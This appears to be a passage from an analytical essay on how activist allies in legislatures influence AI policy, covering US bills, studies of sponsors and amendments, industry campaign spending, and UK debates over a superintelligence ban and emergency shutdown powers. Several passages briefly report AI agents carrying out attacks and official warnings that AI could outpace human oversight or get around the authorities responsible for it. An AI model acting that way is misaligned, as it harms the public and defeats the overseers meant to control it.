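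The FRONTIER Act had run into the same dispute that delayed the oil spill law. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding certain new obligations for AI developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but that Obernolte had not agreed. With Democrats about to take control of the House, Trahan could consider going ahead without him, although a bill from one party would be easier for Trump to veto.

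Restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China were closer to passing. Bills to impose them had also existed for months, and gained support in November after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favoured adding restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Republicans and their leaders already worried about China, and the scandal strengthened that concern. Trump and Johnson had rejected the concern raised by the attack on Hugging Face, and the members who wanted to act on it had no similar way to bypass them.

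## Whether recruited allies deliver policy

The bills that followed the attack on Hugging Face were still not law in early December 2026. Most bills fail, whether or not a movement supports them. So a movement that has gained allies still needs to know whether they can pass legislation and whether they will stay loyal long enough to try.

### Two studies of what allies achieve

Sociologists have followed more than 12,000 environmental bills that members of Congress introduced between 1973 and 1996. They used event history analysis, which estimates how quickly something happens and what speeds it up, to show how the time a bill took to become law depended on who sponsored it and what environmentalists were doing at the time.

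Bills did better when the sponsor's voting record on the environment was near the middle of Congress than when it was extreme. Bills also became law faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations. The researchers had expected protest by constituents to speed bills up too, but it made no difference.

The result for sponsors is a problem for movements, because the legislators who most agree with them often have extreme records. A bill needs votes from centrist members, who may trust a moderate sponsor to have written something they can accept. But moderates may also propose smaller changes. Suppose a committed legislator in the tenants' state introduces a bill to test the water in every rented home, while a moderate introduces one to test it in schools. If only the schools bill passes, the moderate looks like the more effective ally, although the tenants have gained much less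 than they wanted.

Research on Chile is more encouraging about committed allies. In 2022 López published an analysis of 1,669 proposed amendments to bills that mattered to LGBT and labour activists. López, who also carried out the interviews with Chilean activists and legislators under the name López Moreno, again identified allies by their dealings with activists. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each characteristic of an amendment changed its odds of passing.

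López found that allies made amendments more likely to pass. The same allies could also change the content of bills when political conditions became more favourable, which fits the mediation model well. He attributes this influence over content to their reputation as supporters of the movement.

The two results can both be true because the researchers made different comparisons. The American research covered only sponsors of environmental bills and tested whether moderates did better than those with extreme records. López tested whether legislators who worked with activists did better than those who didn't. An ally by his definition can be fairly moderate, as the right-wing legislator Daniela was.

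Amending a bill is also easier than passing one, because someone else has already got the bill moving. Suppose that in the tenants' state, 6% of bills from moderates become law, compared with 3% of bills from the tenants' committed allies. But suppose legislators accept 40% of amendments from those allies and 25% of amendments from other members. The tenants would then do best to ask a moderate to sponsor the schools bill and a committed ally to propose an amendment adding rented homes.

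Neither set of researchers could assign sponsors or allies at random. Chilean activists may have chosen to work with legislators who were already good at getting amendments passed. If so, some of the apparent effect of an alliance is due to the legislators' skill.

### Why allies drift

An ally who helps with this year's bill may be less helpful in three years. In *Can movements keep politicians from inevitably selling out?*, Engler and Engler describe American politicians who arrive in Washington promising change and slowly adopt its habits. They attribute this mostly to the institutions around a politician and much less to her character.

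Party leaders control committee seats, so a new member who wants a good one has a reason not to criticise them. She also has to raise money. Steve Israel, a former Democratic congressman, said he spent at most two hours a day raising money before the Supreme Court loosened the limits on campaign spending in 2010, and sometimes four hours afterwards. Parties expect their members to raise money for the party as well. Thomas Massie, a Republican, recalled hearing as a newcomer that committee seats "all have prices".

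Members of Congress also hear from some people much more than others. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat elected in 2018, attended a training week for new members and counted four chief executives and no labour leaders among the speakers. Members who resist business interests may face retaliation. Senator Bernie Sanders said colleagues had privately liked his proposal to break up large banks but expected Wall Street to finance their opponents if they voted for it.

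A legislator can give in to these pressures without changing her mind. She may still think landlords should test for lead, but decide to wait until she has the committee seat, and then until after the next election.

Engler and Engler think movements can keep their allies by giving them what they would otherwise get from the party and donors. Small donations can replace money from business, as they did in Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, which raised more than $231 million from 2.8 million people. Movements can train staff, find academics to draft proposals and defend politicians who are attacked. Groups such as the Socialists in Office committee in New York give legislators like-minded colleagues who will support them.

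This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The essay's examples come mainly from well-known left-wing politicians, and it doesn't compare similar politicians with and without a movement behind them. Ocasio-Cortez may have stayed loyal because of her supporters' help, her own convictions or a district that likes her views. At the end of her first term, she said she was unsure about staying in politics, despite strong support from outside Congress.

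Movements also have to judge whether an ally is drifting away from them or compromising to get a bill passed. Research on environmental bills suggests that a sponsor near the middle has a better chance of passing something, so a legislator who softens her bill may be abandoning the tenants or making the changes it needs to pass. Clara's organisation in Chile treated Juan's compromise as a betrayal and lost him altogether.

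### Candidates who disagree with their backers

Spending money on a candidate gives donors an even weaker hold than a long alliance does. Leading the Future, the AI industry's network, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida in November. NDTV Profit reports that he then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. As governor he can sign such rules into law, and the funders can do little except refuse to help him next time.

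Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of the network's main beneficiaries in the congressional races. He has called for "federal guardrails" to make AI development careful and transparent, and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". His position is less clearly a defection than Donalds's, because Leading the Future says it wants federal rules too. Whether McAdams has defected depends on how strict his rules would be and whether they would override state laws.

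Both men had good reason to listen to voters, who were growing uneasy about AI. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's money. Jacquez wants stricter rules, so he has an interest in this being true, but the two cases are consistent with it. Other recipients have stayed closer to the network. For example, Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed the need to preserve American innovation.

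The same uncertainty applies to the candidates Public First supported because they favoured stricter rules. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel wrote AI laws before the network spent anything on either candidate, and that record is a better reason to expect their loyalty than the network's support.

### The approvals a federal law needs

Even completely loyal allies have to get a bill past several groups of people, any of whom can stop it.

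| Who must agree | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Committees in the House and Senate | Chairmen who are willing to take up the bill |
| Leaders of each chamber | A place on the timetable |
| House of Representatives | A majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote |
| Senate | 60 of 100 votes to end debate, then a majority to pass the bill |
| Both chambers | Agreement on identical wording |
| President | A signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto |

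An ordinary bill can fail at each step. Suppose an AI safety bill has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages: the committees, the House, the Senate and the president. If the chances are independent, the bill has a 24 per cent chance of becoming law. New allies who raise its chance in the House to 90 per cent raise its overall chance only to 31 per cent. Supporters can sometimes avoid a step, for example by adding their proposal to the annual defence bill, which has its own place on the timetable.

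Ten successful candidates from Public First's list make up about 2 per cent of Congress, and some of them, such as Valerie Foushee and Celeste Maloy, were already members. If every Democrat in the new Senate supported an AI safety bill, it would still need about four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and President Trump could then veto it.

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told advocates of regulation that nothing could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. His own network has the same problem, because it wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a national framework, which 41 senators can block. A few new members of Congress are therefore more useful to AI safety advocates in defending state laws than in passing a national one, particularly if they know those laws as well as Wiener and Rutinel do.

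New members can also draft bills, question witnesses and look for Republican partners, so that a proposal is ready if the president changes his mind or leaves office. Maloy, a Republican, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. A narrow bill like this may attract members who would reject a broad one.

### From a signature to a bill in Britain

A British government with a Commons majority can pass most of what it wants, so its critics have fewer places to block a law than critics in Washington do. The government also controls most of Parliament's time, so allies outside it can propose laws but usually need ministers' agreement to pass them. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's extinction statement by May 2026, and ControlAI then asked for more.

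| Date in 2026 | What allies did | Known support | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Alex Sobel proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers | 11 MPs | Did not endorse it |
| 8 September | Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | MPs from several parties | Opposed it |
| 11 September | MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister | More than 70 | Refused to back the ban |
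| September | Lord Clement-Jones proposed shutdown powers in the Lords | Several peers | Rejected them |
| 19 November | Ben Lake opened a Commons debate on advanced AI | Not a vote on a law | Already planning international rules |

Sobel wanted to attach his amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already going through Parliament. The amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, though they could have challenged an order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* names George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, among the supporters. Eleven MPs backed the amendment, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement, which suggests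 that a campaign can lose much of its support when it asks for a specific power.

The bill Sobel introduced in September was much more ambitious. ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would make developing superintelligence in the UK a crime, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

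The bill would define an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the human authorities responsible for it. People may not know whether a system can do this until someone has built it, so ControlAI proposes letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. Much of the bill's practical effect would depend on what ministers count as precursors.

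A bill from a backbencher rarely becomes law, because it gets little time and usually lacks the government's support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

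Parliament listed the bill's second reading, when MPs debate its main principles, for 13 November. Mondaq, which publishes articles by lawyers, expected the bill to go little further without the government's support. It also thought the government was unlikely to announce a new AI bill of its own before late 2027, because the current session of Parliament had only begun in May.

Lord Clement-Jones, one of ControlAI's signatories, had meanwhile taken up the idea of shutdown powers in the House of Lords. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse systems abroad. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to make the world safe, but a less convincing objection to the peers' proposal, which was to give ministers an emergency power for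 when a system threatened lives or essential services. Such a power could still help if the dangerous system was running in a British data centre.

### The government's own clause

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

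The government added its own clause on AI to the cyber security bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

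ControlAI's allies could regard this as a partial success. They had asked for a power over AI in this bill, and ministers had refused but then proposed a different one. Governments often do this to satisfy some critics without accepting their wording. Other peers also wanted changes to the bill. Lord Tarassenko, for example, wanted to give legal powers to the AI Security Institute.

But ministers had their own reasons to want such a power. Anthropic had recently decided not to give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to Mondaq. By October companies were again giving the institute early access to major American models, but the episode had shown that a company could withhold it. A government that relies on voluntary access might seek a right to inspect companies even if no backbencher had raised the issue.

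### What moved Burnham

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his proposal for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI systems, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He did not propose to ban superintelligence.

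His case rested mainly on a letter from the AI Security Institute dated 29 November, parts of which he read aloud. The institute published it on 30 November at his request (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could soon improve faster than people's ability to oversee it. It was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems.

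Burnham's warning closely follows the institute's argument, so that argument is the most likely source of what he said that day. But the letter can't explain everything he did, because he had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, as Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. A prime minister may also cite official experts to justify a decision he has already made.

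The institute had influenced the government before the letter. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan sent Parliament a statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). It cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and describes the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. The letter from the 70 parliamentarians came four days later, so it can't have prompted the statement, though their earlier speeches and the May amendment might have.

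The incidents gave everyone else's warnings more force. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, after a summer of attacks by AI agents, had caused lawmakers around the world to "wake up". His account is useful evidence because he has a strong incentive to credit his own organisation's briefings instead, although he was also trying to persuade readers that this was the moment to act.

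Just before Burnham spoke, another attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed suggested the hackers had used AI tools. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A prime minister can explain an attack on pensions to voters more easily than an extinction risk. But hackers using AI are a different problem from AI escaping human control, and Burnham could have responded to the attack by strengthening computer security without mentioning loss of control.

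The G20 plan is the best evidence for the allies' influence, because the parliamentarians had asked Burnham to use the presidency in this way less than two weeks before his September promise. But they wanted a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, and he adopted the forum without the prohibition. Britain was about to lead the G20 anyway, so his own officials could easily have suggested it. Lake asked for the same thing in November, after Burnham had made the promise, in a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports was the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

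LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham credited someone inside the government, Narayan, with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the issue. He said he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He didn't say who persuaded him, but that person may have influenced him more than anyone who signed a letter. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but so had many others, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing.

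The incidents and the institute probably account for most of Burnham's change, because they explain both its timing and his emphasis on losing control of AI. Their effects are hard to separate, since the institute studies such incidents and reported one of its own. The allies may have made the G20 plan more likely and shown Burnham that politicians from several parties would support him. There is little evidence that they changed his mind about the danger, and they had not persuaded him to accept the law they wanted.

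Two days after the hearing, Times Radio asked Narayan about human extinction. He said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, but argued that Britain would be safe in the long term only if it built its own AI, shaped by British values. The compact's four principles don't include a limit on superintelligence, and the next task for ControlAI's allies is to get one added. If ministers add one after the allies have pressed for it and the institute hasn't, that would be better evidence of the allies' influence than anything Burnham said in November.
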